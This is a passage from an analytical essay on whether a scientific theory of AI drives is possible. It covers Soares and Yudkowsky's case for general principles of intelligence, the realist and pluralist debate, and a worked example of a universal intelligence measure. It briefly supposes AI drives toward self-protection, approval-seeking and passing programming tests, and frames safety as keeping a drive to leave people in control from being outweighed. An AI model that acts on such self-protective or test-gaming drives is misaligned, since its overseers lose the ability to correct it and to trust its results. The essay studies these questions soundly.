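Some people think that a theory isn't needed, since developers have come this far by trial and error. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare AI with the steam engine, which also began with tinkering. As engineers raised pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led governments to investigate, and safety came to depend on a proper theory of heat. The precedent is reasonable but a little less comforting than it sounds, because the engineers could study exploded boilers, while Soares is worried about a failure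 that nobody could study afterwards.

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky respond to doubts that a theory can be found by arguing that intelligence shows regularities, and that regularities usually have a cause we can discover. Bees can build hives but not dams. Human brains evolved among people who chipped stone handaxes, yet much the same brains later invented farming, guns and nuclear reactors. Soares and Yudkowsky conclude that human brains must rely on something more general than specialised machinery for each task, since otherwise people would have had to evolve a part of the brain for reactors before they could build one.

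They also point out that scientists have often been wrong when they declared something beyond explanation. In 1903 the physicist Lord Kelvin still thought that life required a "vital principle" beyond physics and chemistry. Some questions about intelligence that once seemed hopelessly vague, such as what makes one hypothesis simpler than another, now have mathematical answers.

This is a good argument that intelligence has general principles, but a weaker one about drives, because the people who chipped handaxes and the people who built reactors had similar brains and often wanted very different things. In Soares and Yudkowsky's comparison with fire, scientists understand what fire is and can control it, but they can't predict which ember will fly off a burning log first. A particular AI's drives might be understandable and controllable, like the fire, or unpredictable, like the embers.

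Even if an AI's drives are as unpredictable as embers from a fire, developers might be able to control them, just as a fireplace screen stops embers without anyone predicting their paths. The equivalent of the screen would be a theory that couldn't predict the exact mixture of drives but could show that no other drive would ever outweigh, say, the drive to leave people in control. Such a theory would explain less than a full theory but might be more useful.

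*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces much of the disagreement to two views of intelligence. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity that different minds have to different degrees, while pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of creature and its surroundings, with no single law behind them. For example, a desert ant finds its way home by tracking how far and in which direction it has walked. This works very well in a featureless desert but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are a better guide.

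Realists have tried to put such abilities on one scale. A well-known definition measures an agent's intelligence by how well it does in every possible environment, with a weight for each:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} w_\mu V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $V_\mu^\pi$ is how well agent $\pi$ does in environment $\mu$, and $w_\mu$ is that environment's weight. Suppose the ant scores 9 in the desert and 2 in the forest, while an animal that uses landmarks scores 3 and 8. If the desert has weight 0.7 and the forest 0.3, the ant wins by 6.9 to 4.5. With the weights reversed, it loses by 4.1 to 6.5. Pluralists would say the ranking reflects only the choice of weights.

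A realist can reply that both animals are solving the same problem, finding a good route with limited information, by different methods. Pluralists answer that the shared problem exists only in the observer's description, since an ant isn't trying to plan a route in general. Realists also point out that physics has universal laws although the world is full of complicated things. Pluralists think this assumes the point in dispute, that intelligence is built from universal parts. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism has an awkward consequence. If every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word explains very little.

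The dispute matters in practice for the company with its assistant. If realists are right, lessons about drives in one system may carry over to very different ones, and Omohundro's predictions about self-protection may apply to any sufficiently capable AI. If pluralists are right, a drive for approval in conversation might follow different laws from a drive to pass tests in programming, and researchers would have to study each separately. Someone could also believe in general principles but work on one setting at a time because nobody can yet measure anything more general.

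*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues for something narrower, that there will be a theory of how networks learn. It presents singular learning theory as one of several routes to that theory, but acknowledges that training large models "remains more alchemy than science". Such a theory could succeed without settling what intelligence is. To predict an AI's drives, it would still need to connect the mechanics of learning with what the system wants, and that connection might be simple in one setting and too complicated to work out in another.

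To make progress on the dispute, researchers could fit a law to how assistants behave in conversation and test whether it forecasts how coding agents behave. Repeated success across very different tasks would support the realists. If every setting needed its own law, developers could still use those laws where they had data, but they would have no law for a setting no AI had been in.
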